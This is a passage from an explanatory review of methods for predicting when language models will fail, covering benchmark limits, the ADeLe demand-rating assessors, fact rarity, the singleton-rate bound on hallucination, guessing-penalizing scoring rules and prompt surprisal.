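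Noise in the tasks may explain some of the failed predictions. CEI had only 31 questions, so a single model's score has a margin of error of up to about 18 points either way, which is too uncertain for any predictor to do well. The negative result for SARC7 is harder to attribute to noise, because SARC7 had about 100 questions and accuracy on it correlated with the commonsense scores before the test on unfamiliar families.

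The larger limitation is the choice of models. All 23 have public weights, have between 1 and 72 billion parameters, and come from families released between 2022 and 2024. They include OPT and Pythia, which were not trained to follow instructions, so part of the benchmarks' predictive power may come from the difference between older and newer kinds of model. Today's leading models have gone through far more reinforcement learning and usually reason before they answer. They also score so close to the maximum on the older benchmarks that their scores vary little, which leaves little to base a prediction on.

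For a company choosing among current models, a lead of a few points on HellaSwag is therefore a poor reason to expect fewer mistakes in customer conversations.

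## Predicting failures from the demands of a task

A model's overall score doesn't show which questions it is likely to get wrong, so people usually judge by how hard a question looks. If a model can do university physics, they expect it to manage simple arithmetic too, as they would expect of a physicist.

### Human judgments of difficulty

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, 2024) tested this expectation on 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. They used additions, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions, and editing tasks such as putting a patient's drugs in alphabetical order. For each kind of question, they chose a measure of how hard people expect it to be, such as the number of letters in an anagram. They converted these measures to a common scale, the percentage of people expected to fail. Adding 24,427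 and 7,120 scores about 35, and unscrambling a 16-letter word scores about 97.

These scores predicted success fairly well, since all the models got fewer questions right as difficulty rose. But low difficulty did not guarantee success. No Llama model got 60% of the easiest questions right, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions. The one exception was easy science questions, which GPT-4 answered almost perfectly.

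A measure can rank questions well even if no group of questions has an acceptable error rate. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions right, 60% of medium ones and 20% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Ranking the questions by difficulty gives an AUROC of 0.82, but the 10% error rate on easy questions is still too high for a company that needs it below 5%.

"Easiest" here means easiest within each set. Zhou and colleagues' example city questions all have difficulty scores above 91, so even the easiest ones may be hard for most people. The anagrams are better evidence because they include three-letter words, and the GPT models still made mistakes on the easy ones. Early models often avoided questions they couldn't answer, but later ones more often gave plausible wrong answers. Human checkers frequently missed these errors on difficult questions, so checking didn't make up for the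 problem.

Current models do much better on simple questions. In the November 2026 test by Kelly and colleagues, the five best models got nearly all the elementary questions right in single attempts, but they were less consistent when questions were repeated or varied. Because that was a different test, it can't show how far the original failure rates have fallen, but it suggests that models can still get easy questions wrong.

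People also judge a model by the answers they have already seen, which can make a better model less useful. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, give an example with two models. Model A can only do arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user who tries both may correctly use A only for arithmetic but conclude that B can do all mathematics. If the user then gives B equal numbers of all three kinds of question, B fails on a third of them, while A never fails. In their notation, the accuracy that matters is

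$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\; t(x, f(x)),$$

where h(x | f) is the share of the model's work that consists of question x, and t is 1 if model f answers it correctly and 0 otherwise. On a benchmark, the shares are the same for every model, so a model that gets everything right that its rival does can't score lower. When people choose the questions, the shares depend on what they believe about the model. Vafa and colleagues prove that, unless one of the two models is always right or always wrong, some pattern of use makes the weaker one come out ahead.

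To find out how people form these beliefs, the researchers ran an online survey with questions from 79 benchmark tasks. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered another question, and could then revise their estimate. Most random pairs of questions led to no revision, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs that would. They collected 18,972 responses. The revisions followed regular patterns, and BERT, a small language model from 2018, predicted them better than larger and newer models.

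When mistakes mattered little, larger models matched people's expectations better. When mistakes mattered a lot, the trend reversed, and more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people chose for them, because people became overconfident after a short interaction. Participants saw only one answer before revising each estimate, so the results are better evidence about first impressions than about the expectations of someone who has used the same model for months. The models tested are also old.

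The near-chance results in Carlini's GPT-4 forecasting challenge seem to contradict the fairly good predictions from human difficulty scores. Perhaps people can tell a hard addition problem from an easy one but don't know how a model's skill at addition compares with its skill at anagrams. Reading the model's explanation may not help them much. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* cites a study by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made users more confident in an answer, whether or not it was right.

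### How ADeLe rates questions and models

If a single impression of difficulty is too crude, one could rate separately each ability that a question requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature* in 2026, does this with a method called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". A demand level is a rating of how much of one ability or kind of knowledge an instance requires. The method has 18 rating scales:

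| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Abilities (11) | Attention and search; understanding text; producing text; forming concepts and abstractions; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; modeling other people's minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Applied sciences; everyday life; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities |
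| Other sources of difficulty (2) | Atypicality (how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere); volume (how long a competent person would need) |

Each scale runs from 0 (not needed) to 5 or above and has a rubric that describes every level and gives three example questions for each. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10 can solve a level-2 question, one in 100 a level-3 question, and so on. The researchers based this rule on education statistics and applied it to all the scales, so these figures are not measured success rates. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away may be level 4 for modeling minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

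The list includes volume because test designers often make a question harder by combining several easy ones. Ten simple additions scored as a single item are harder to get entirely right than one addition, but they don't require more mathematical ability. The researchers also record how hard the answer is to guess. A multiple-choice question with four options gets 75 out of 100 because a random guess fails 75% of the time.

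Rating thousands of questions by hand would take too long, so GPT-4o does it. It receives the rubric and a question, reasons step by step and gives a level. The researchers ran it on 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings. To check them, five of the researchers rated 50 questions per scale and discussed their larger disagreements. On an index where values above 0.7 count as good, GPT-4o's agreement with the ratings after discussion averaged 0.86, while the five researchers' agreement with each other before discussion averaged 0.83. Outsiders might agree less, since the five had helped to write the paper.

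The next step is to measure a model's abilities. The researchers run the model on all the questions and take one scale at a time. To stop other demands from confusing the picture, they keep a question only if no other demand has a higher level than the one of interest. They then calculate the success rate at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(d-a)}}$$

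Here d is the demand level, k is the steepness of the curve and a is the model's ability. When d equals a, the chance of success is 50%. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. It will therefore fail often on level-4 questions and sometimes on level-3 ones, so a company that needs reliable answers has to keep its questions well below the model's ability.

Adding hard questions to a test lowers a model's average accuracy but doesn't change this ability score much. Llama 3.1 405B got 62% of the natural-science questions right. If the researchers had included each of the 699 level-5 questions 500 times, its accuracy would have fallen below 40%, but its ability score would still have been 4.3.

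Ability scores can also explain large gaps between similar-looking tests. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 scored 61.8% on the easier part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, and 13.3% on the harder part. The reasoning demands are mostly around level 3 in the easier part and level 4 in the harder part. The model's ability lies in that range, where its success rate falls most steeply as demands increase.

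### From ratings to a prediction

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* illustrates prediction with a simplified model that has only four abilities. The model's ability levels are (1, 2, 4, 2), and the question's demands on those abilities are (0, 4, 1, 0). The last row below is calculated from the curve above with k set to 1.

| | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Ability 3 | Ability 4 |
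|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's level | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Question's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference | +1 | −2 | +3 | +2 |
| Chance of success, from this ability alone | 73% | 12% | 95% | 88% |

The model falls short on the second ability, so the researchers predict failure. If someone rewrote the question to need only level 1 of that ability, the chance listed for it in the table would rise from 12% to 73%. Improving the third ability would barely help.

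Real predictions are less clear-cut, because strengths may partly make up for weaknesses. The supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* tests a formula that combines the separate chances $p_i$ into one:

$$S = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i^{\,r}\right)^{1/r}$$

With r = 1, the formula is the ordinary average, which gives 67% in the example. Lower values of r give more weight to the weakest ability. The researchers tried three values on real questions, and r = 0.25 ranked successes and failures best. It gives 57% in the example if guessing is left out. So this version would rate success as slightly more likely than failure on a question that the simple comparison predicts the model will fail. With all 18 scales, a single shortfall would count for even less.

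On the real questions, this formula reached an average AUROC of 0.76. An assessor that doesn't use the ability scores did better. It is a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the logical reasoning demand is above 3, and ends with an estimate. The assessor is trained on the 18 ratings, the guessing score and a record of which questions the model got right, so it learns which shortfalls matter and how they combine.

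### How well the assessor predicts

The researchers trained a separate assessor for each of 15 models, the newest of which dates from around the start of 2025. They compared these with two assessors that work from the text of the question. One is a fine-tuned copy of Llama 3.1 8B, and the other is a random forest that uses word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The *Nature* supplement adds a simpler method, in which GPT-4o rates each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. The table gives the AUROC, with the calibration error in brackets. Both are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

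| What the assessor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.75 (0.04) |
| Question text, fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.12) |
| Question text, word embeddings | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.48 (0.11) |
| One difficulty rating | 0.73 (0.00) | 0.70 (0.04) | 0.70 (0.09) |

For "familiar tasks", the assessor trained on other questions from the same tasks. For "new tasks", the researchers held back whole tasks, but other parts of the same benchmark could stay in the training data, so an assessor could be tested on biology questions after training on chemistry questions in the same format. The last column, where they held back whole benchmarks, is closest to the situation of a company whose customers ask questions unlike those in exams. Even there, part of the score probably comes from distinguishing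 easy benchmarks from hard ones.

On familiar tasks, the demand-based assessor ranks questions no better than the fine-tuned Llama does, but its probabilities are more accurate. Its advantage in ranking appears on new benchmarks. There, the assessor that uses word embeddings is slightly worse than chance on average, and its AUROC for GPT-4o is only 0.40, because it had learned which words went with success in the training benchmarks and those patterns reversed elsewhere. The demand-based assessor does much better, with an AUROC of 0.75, but it still ranks a failure above a success in a quarter of pairs.

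The calibration error of 0.04, or about four percentage points, is encouraging for estimating how many questions in a large batch a model will get right. But it is an average, so it can hide larger errors in opposite directions on separate benchmarks.

AUROC fell more from familiar tasks to new benchmarks for models that reason before answering (by 0.08 to 0.14) than for the other models (by 0.03 to 0.09).

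| Model | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

Across the six reasoning models, the full set of 18 ratings averaged about 0.70 on new benchmarks, and the single difficulty rating averaged about 0.69. For the two largest models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the single rating did slightly better. Nearly all of today's leading models reason before answering, so a company has little reason to expect 18 scales to rank its unfamiliar questions much better than one. The full set was still clearly better calibrated. For o1, its calibration error was 0.015, compared with 0.058 for the single rating.

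One of the two main reasons the researchers give for the weaker results is that 20 benchmarks leave many combinations of demands uncovered. Chemistry questions, for example, require a mix of knowledge and reasoning that few of the other tests share. The researchers expect that a broader set of questions would make predictions for new benchmarks as good as those for familiar tasks. This is plausible but still a hypothesis.

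They also note that very hard questions are scarce. The best models succeed well over half the time at some level-5 demands, so the assessor's data include few questions that such a model almost always fails. This helps explain why strong models are hard to predict in general, but it explains the drop on new benchmarks less well, because all three tests use the same questions. Holding back a whole benchmark could still worsen the shortage if that benchmark contained most of the hard questions of some kind. The shortage will matter more as models improve, and the researchers propose extending the scales to level 10 and adding harder questions.

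Errors in grading and rating and the models' own inconsistency also limit how well any predictor can score. In a hand check of 100 graded answers, 98 grades were right.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a blog post about the research, reports a more impressive accuracy of about 88% on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That number closely matches GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks, so it is probably a ranking score mislabeled as accuracy. The difference matters because predictions can be accurate without being useful. Someone who predicted that o1 would get every question right would be correct 84% of the time but would have an AUROC of 0.5.

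### What the predictions cost

Once the ratings exist, training the assessor for one model takes about four seconds on a laptop, while the fine-tuned Llama needed about 300 hours on a graphics processor. But each new question also needs ratings, and using a separate prompt for each of the 18 scales could cost more than asking a cheap model the question itself.

Fewer scales may be enough. The supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* reports an AUROC of 0.74 on new benchmarks using the guessing score and ratings on only five scales: knowing what one knows, knowledge of formal sciences, abstraction, logical reasoning, and identifying relevant information. This result is almost as good as that from the full set. But the most useful scales differed between model families, so a company would have to check whether these five also work for its model.

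It is also possible to measure abilities with fewer questions. Removing redundant ones left 6,179 and produced nearly the same ability profiles.

Some of the predictive power comes from atypicality, volume and the guessing score, which have little to do with ability. With only these three features, the assessor reaches 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks. With only the other 16 scales, it reaches 0.83 and 0.73, so those scales provide most of the predictive power. The guessing score would be much less useful to a company whose users ask open-ended questions, because it would be close to 100 for every question.

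### Everyday questions

The method has a bigger problem with the everyday failures that people find most surprising. By the researchers' rule of thumb, a question that most people can answer belongs at level 1 or below. The car wash question would be in this group, since most people in Opper's survey got it right. But the set contains a negligible number of questions with every demand below level 2. The researchers chose benchmarks on which models at the level of GPT-4 scored below 75%, to avoid too many trivial questions. This makes sense for measuring strong models, but it leaves out most of the easy questions that could show where those models still fail.

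With no data at that level, one has to extend the curve, on the assumption that models are more likely to answer easier questions correctly. If k is 1, a model with an ability of 4 would have a 95% chance of success on a level-1 question. Yet most of the models in Opper's test never got the car wash question right. A rater who noticed the trap might give the question a higher level for identifying relevant information, which would bring the prediction closer to the test results.

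GPT-4o may not be a good rater for this purpose. Most of its answers on BrainBench were wrong, so it could easily miss a hidden requirement and rate the question as trivial. The researchers checked whether GPT-4o's ratings were further from human ratings on questions it got wrong. They found little connection, with an average correlation of −0.06, though correlations for individual scales ranged from −0.35 to 0.38, with only 50 questions per scale. Using DeepSeek-V3 as the rater instead gave similar predictions. Both checks used questions from the existing benchmarks, which contain few everyday traps, so they don't show whether GPT-4o can rate such questions accurately.

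None of the scales measures common sense directly. The everyday knowledge scale covers things that most adults in a society learn, such as the names of athletes and local traditions. The researchers exclude facts such as needing a spoon for soup, which they expect other scales to cover. Spatial reasoning and modeling other people's minds are the obvious candidates, but the evidence on both is thin:

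- Most of the benchmarks require no modeling of minds at all, and only about 300 questions contribute to that ability score. At level 5, the margin of error for a model's success rate is about 9 percentage points either way, compared with 1 or 2 for most kinds of knowledge.
- Spatial questions cover a narrow range of levels, with very few at levels 1 and 2. Among questions where spatial reasoning was the main demand, a higher level did not go with more failures.
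- Only 545 of the 16,108 questions come from tasks that claim to test common sense, and all of those are about time.

The researchers reply that these scales are only weakly linked to success because of the available benchmarks, and that this is no reason to drop the scales. That is fair, but it also means the good average results apply mostly to exam questions in science, law and mathematics.

One result in the profiles may bear on everyday reasoning. Reasoning models kept succeeding at higher levels of identifying relevant information and modeling minds, while other models generally leveled off around level 4. The result for modeling minds is tentative because few questions tested it. If the car wash failure comes from giving too much weight to an irrelevant distance, reasoning models should do better on it.

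More everyday questions would fill some of these gaps but wouldn't help much where small changes in wording decide the outcome. The researchers acknowledge that two similar phrasings would usually get the same ratings even if a model answers them differently. For example, the car wash and gift card questions from Li and colleagues have opposite answers but probably almost the same demands, so the assessor would give them similar chances of success, even for a model that always recommends driving.

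Fabricated facts raise a separate problem, because the assessor is trained only on successes and failures. Abstentions count as failures, so the assessor can't distinguish an invented birthday from an answer of "I don't know". The knowledge scales don't help, because they rate the question and not the model's tendency to guess. *General Scales* trains a separate assessor for each model, so someone could retrain it to predict false answers, using records that mark abstentions separately. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations* proposes a broader extension from abilities to propensities, meaning what a model tends to do. The post is by one of the researchers, who acknowledges a likely bias in favor of the method.

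## Predicting fabricated facts from how rare a fact is in the training text

Answering a question about a stranger's birthday requires little besides knowing the date, so rating the question's demands does little to predict whether a model will get it right. How often the date appeared in the training text matters more.

Many facts fall somewhere between arbitrary ones, such as birthdays, and ones that follow from rules, such as the answer to a sum. A person's name can be a good clue to their nationality, for example, but not to their birthday.

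### Accuracy and frequency

To measure how often a fact appears in models' training text, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the documents that mention both the subject of a quiz question and its answer. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The largest version of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of questions right when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

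How often a fact appears in the training text probably affects a model's accuracy, and is not just a sign of how easy the question is. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell most on the questions that originally had many relevant documents.

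Counting documents that contain the answer requires knowing the answer, so Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, tried to predict success from the question alone. They wrote PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on famous and obscure subjects, and measured fame by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. For the best version of GPT-3, the correlation between fame and a right answer was roughly 0.4, so fame helped predict accuracy but left much of it unexplained. Accuracy also depended on the kind of fact. For example, models often named the right country even for obscure subjects, apparently by using the subject's name as a clue.

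Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15% and GPT-3, which is many times larger, scored 19%. The 2026 survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* still describes improvements as concentrated on common facts.

Results for newer models are more mixed. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), which scores the individual facts in long answers, GPT-5 scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on popular subjects and between 0.50 and 0.63 on rare ones. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compared three models on 200 subjects at each of three levels of popularity. In the table, precision is the share of a model's statements that were correct, and recall is the share of known facts that the model stated.

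| Model | Measure | Least popular | Middle | Most popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 69% | 64% | 62% |
| | Recall | 34% | 34% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 37% | 43% | 48% |
| | Recall | 35% | 37% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 46% | 43% | 43% |
| | Recall | 9% | 9% | 9% |

DeepSeek V3.2 follows the pattern from 2022. GPT-5.4 gave more of the known facts about popular subjects than about less popular ones, but a larger share of its statements about popular subjects was wrong. This may be because it attempts more claims about popular subjects and is more selective about the others.

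Errors about popular subjects are also more often based on real associations. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates these errors, such as naming the city where a politician made a career as their birthplace, from errors with no such basis. For the least viewed subjects, 5% of answers were right, 1% were errors based on an association and 94% were errors with no such basis. For the most viewed subjects, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%.

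Rarity strongly predicted errors here, but most errors can still come from famous subjects if users mainly ask about those. Suppose users ask 900 questions about the most viewed subjects and 100 about the least viewed. At these rates, the model would make 432 errors on the first group and 95 on the second, so withholding all answers about the least viewed subjects would prevent only 18% of the errors.

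When a model gives a wrong answer, it also tends to rank the right one higher for well-known facts than for rare ones. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) measured how highly models ranked the first token of the right answer when they gave a wrong answer with high confidence. For Mistral 7B, a small open model, the median rank was 6 for well-known facts and 42 for rare ones. Asking the model again may therefore sometimes recover a well-known fact, but is much less likely to recover a rare one.

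### Why fitting the training text leads to errors

Kalai and colleagues explain fabrication by comparing the generation of statements with an easier task, sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Suppose half of the statements to be sorted are valid ones from the training distribution and half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can serve as a sorter if one accepts the statements to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

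$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, err_sort is the share of statements it sorts wrongly, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often statements above the cut-off occur in the training distribution and how often the model generates them.

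The proof looks separately at the two ways to sort wrongly:

- **Accepting an error.** The model gives every accepted error a probability above 1/|E|. If it accepts 10% of all possible errors, it must therefore generate them more than 10% of the time.
- **Rejecting a valid statement.** Suppose the rejected valid statements make up 10% of the training distribution. A calibrated model will then generate statements below the cut-off 10% of the time. Valid statements can account for little of this, because there are few of them and each has a tiny probability, so the rest must be errors.

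Adding the two gives the formula, which has a factor of 2 because valid statements and errors each make up half of the sorting task.

If a birthday never appeared in the training text, nothing distinguishes the true date from the 364 false ones. No sorter can do better than a coin toss, so err_sort is about ½ and the minimum error rate is close to 100%. A calibrated model that names a date for such a person will therefore nearly always be wrong.

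Pretraining tends to keep the calibration error δ small, because otherwise one could lower the loss by scaling some of the model's probabilities up or down. Post-training can make δ larger. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart from OpenAI in which GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely match its accuracy before reinforcement learning but not afterwards.

### The case of 20% singletons

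Nobody can list all the facts that are missing from a training text, but it is possible to estimate how often they will come up. Suppose the text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. The singleton rate is

$$sr = \frac{200}{1000} = 20\%$$

If one of the 1,000 statements is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text doesn't give that person's birthday. If users ask about people about as often as the text mentions their birthdays, a new question is like the removed statement, so about 20% of questions will concern birthdays that the model has never seen. A model that always names a date will get about one in 365 of these right by luck, so it will be wrong on nearly 20% of all questions. The estimate behind this argument goes back to Alan Turing.

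The 200 singletons serve only to estimate how many new questions will concern birthdays that are absent from the training text. The model could memorize all 200 and still fail on 20% of new questions. This 20% is a share of questions, not of people, so the model will be wrong more often if users ask mostly about obscure people.

The full theorem subtracts some corrections. With a probability of at least 99%,

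$$\text{err} \geq sr - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where N is the number of training statements and |E| is 364 for birthdays. If δ is zero and the singleton rate is 20%, the guaranteed minimum is about 18% with 100 million statements and about 8% with one million. With 100,000 statements, the corrections exceed 20% and the theorem guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get by with an error rate of about 20% when N is large, so the minimum is close to what is achievable.

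The theorem assumes that each right answer is random and unrelated to the others, so no clue helps in guessing it. It also assumes that the training text is free of errors and states each fact in only one way, though Kalai and colleagues expect models trained on more realistic text to make more errors. Finally, it assumes that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training text, which is unlikely for most products.

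### Tests and criticism of the bound

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They first trained very simple models, which choose each item from the one before it, on lists of film facts. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. The gap between the two is consistent with the theory, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

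They then trained four small language models on invented biographies, and facts that appeared only once in the training text again led to more fabrication. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut one model's false statements by roughly 40%, because the model became overconfident about those examples and less often stated facts it had barely learned. In two other models, repetition helped only at the start of training and cut false statements by 8–10%.

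Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship between the singleton rate and fabrication varied too much between models and datasets to give reliable coefficients. The singleton rate is therefore more useful for ranking kinds of fact by their risk of fabrication than for forecasting the percentage fabricated. Their models were also very small by current standards.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that making a model less calibrated isn't enough to avoid fabrication, even though the bound subtracts miscalibration. In Kalai and Vempala's earlier version of the theory, a model that makes statements that weren't in its training data will very probably produce falsehoods, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone doesn't remove the problem. However, that version has no questions or abstentions, and it assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to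 be true.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, dispute the assumption about unseen statements because, in science, known patterns make some of them much more plausible than others. They trained models on materials science and genomics data with different shares of facts that appear only once, and a higher share led to more correct discoveries. They argue that models produce falsehoods along with discoveries, and that if half of a model's plausible new candidates are true, it should produce about one falsehood per discovery.

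This criticism means that a high singleton rate is a weaker warning of fabrication in fields such as chemistry, where a model can often make an informed guess. It doesn't apply to birthdays, because no pattern makes one date more plausible than another.

### Why models guess

A model that abstained on unfamiliar birthdays would avoid these errors, but under plain accuracy scoring, a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero. Guessing a random date therefore has a higher expected score (1/365) than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining.

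The remedy is to subtract k points for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

$$p - k(1-p)$$

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is worthwhile only if p − k(1 − p) is positive. To put the break-even point at a chosen confidence t, set the expression to zero at p = t and solve for k:

$$k = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

For a confidence threshold of t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A model that is 80% confident then expects 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points and should answer, while one that is 70% confident expects 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 and should abstain. Kalai and colleagues give a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which must be a mistake, because it would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above 67%. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% gives a penalty of 9.

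They propose stating the threshold in each question's instructions and adding such penalties to the main benchmarks. Otherwise, a model that improves on a specialized hallucination test by abstaining more often could still score lower on the tests that get the most attention.

Right-or-wrong scoring clearly rewards guessing, but it is less clear how much of models' behavior this explains. Kalai and colleagues don't report an experiment that trains the same model under different scoring rules. Leading models also differ greatly in how often they abstain, even though their developers compete on many of the same benchmarks.

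Predicting how often a model will fabricate facts requires estimating both how many answers it won't know and how often it will guess instead of abstaining. The rarity of facts in the training text helps with only the first estimate.

### Is fabrication inevitable?

Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, claim to prove that no training method or design can eliminate hallucination. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, give a slightly stronger version of the theorem. The idea is to number all possible language models and then define the right answers so that every model fails. The right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 differs from the answers of both model 1 and model 2, and so on. Model 50 is then wrong on question 50 and every later one, so every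 model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

Suzuki and colleagues reply that infinitely many errors can still be very rare in use. Suppose users ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, and so on, halving at each step. A model that gets the first 20 questions right and all the others wrong will fail about once in a million uses. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that, with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of hallucination can be made arbitrarily small. But good data is missing for facts like a little-known person's birthday.

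Kalai and colleagues offer a simpler counterexample, a program that never fabricates anything. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise answers "I don't know". This doesn't contradict Xu's theorem, which counts any unacceptable answer as a hallucination, and that can include "I don't know". But people who worry about invented facts have good reason to prefer a definition that excludes such answers.

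The singleton bound therefore concerns base models, which have only been pretrained, and assumes that they answer about as often as their training text does. A system can avoid the bound by abstaining or looking facts up, but one that abstains on almost every question is of little use. Kalai and colleagues also accept that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions are impossible to answer.

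Search helps most with the facts a model remembers least well. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia passage containing the answer, accuracy rose dramatically, especially on rare facts. A real search engine has to find the passage first, and theirs was slightly worse at finding passages for rare facts. If a search finds nothing useful, scoring answers only as right or wrong still rewards the model for guessing.

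*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) objects that the world keeps changing, so no finite training text can guarantee correct answers in the future. This objection applies more strongly to relying on memory than to using search. Abstention can also fail when facts change. If the name of a country's former leader appears thousands of times in the training text, a model may give that name instead of abstaining when asked who leads the country now.

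Fabrication is thus avoidable in principle, but the leading models still do it, including those that abstain often.

### Estimating rarity when the training text is secret

Most companies keep their training text secret, so a customer can't calculate the singleton rate. Public collections of web text are a reasonable substitute. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to each question in five public collections. When the questions were ranked by these counts, the rankings agreed closely across collections, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. A fact that is rare in one large public collection is therefore probably rare in a company's secret training text too, unless the company has bought or written specialized material.

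| What to measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page | They reflect current interest, which may be newer than the training text |
| Number of statements about the subject in Wikidata, a public database of facts | Long entries can result from automatic imports |
| Documents in a public collection that mention both subject and answer | One has to know the answer |
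| Date of the fact, compared with the end of the training text | It is no help with older facts |

*TailNLG* (2026) notes that there is no widely accepted definition of a rare subject. It ranks the subjects within each category, such as artists, by their number of Wikidata statements. The top 20%, which account for most of the statements, count as well known and the rest as rare. A company could start with a similar rule and then move the boundary to where its own model's errors increase.

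All measures of a subject's fame make little-known facts about famous people look common. A pop star's page may get millions of views even if the name of the star's first piano teacher appears in only one interview. Kandpal and colleagues found that the number of documents mentioning the subject did not predict accuracy on questions for which fewer than five documents mentioned both the subject and the answer. It therefore helps to record the kind of fact as well, and to treat exact dates, page numbers and minor relatives as risky for any subject.

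The age of a fact also matters, because anything that happened after the training text ends has a count of zero, however famous it has since become. A newly elected leader could have more page views than almost anyone and still be absent from the training text. Events from the last few months before the cut-off are also risky, because people had little time to write about them.

Mallen and colleagues used a subject's popularity as a rough measure of how rare facts about it are in the training text. Their system searches for supporting text only when popularity falls below a threshold. It improved accuracy on PopQA by up to 10% and halved the cost of using GPT-3. Part of the gain came from not searching when the subject was popular, because retrieved text sometimes caused larger models to give wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly without it.

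## Predicting failures from signals inside the model

The numbers a model computes while it processes a question are more direct evidence of what it has learned than the subject's popularity is. Some of these numbers are available before the model answers, so a company can use them to withhold a question without generating a response. Others are available only during the answer or after several answers, so using them takes more computation.

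### How surprising the prompt is

A language model assigns probabilities to the tokens of a question as well as to those of its answer. The surprisal of a token t is

$$s(t) = -\log_2 P(t \mid \text{earlier tokens})$$

A token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1000 has about 10 bits. Surprisal is the pretraining loss in different units, measured here on the user's question. A sudden spike in surprisal might be a sign that the model will misread the sentence.

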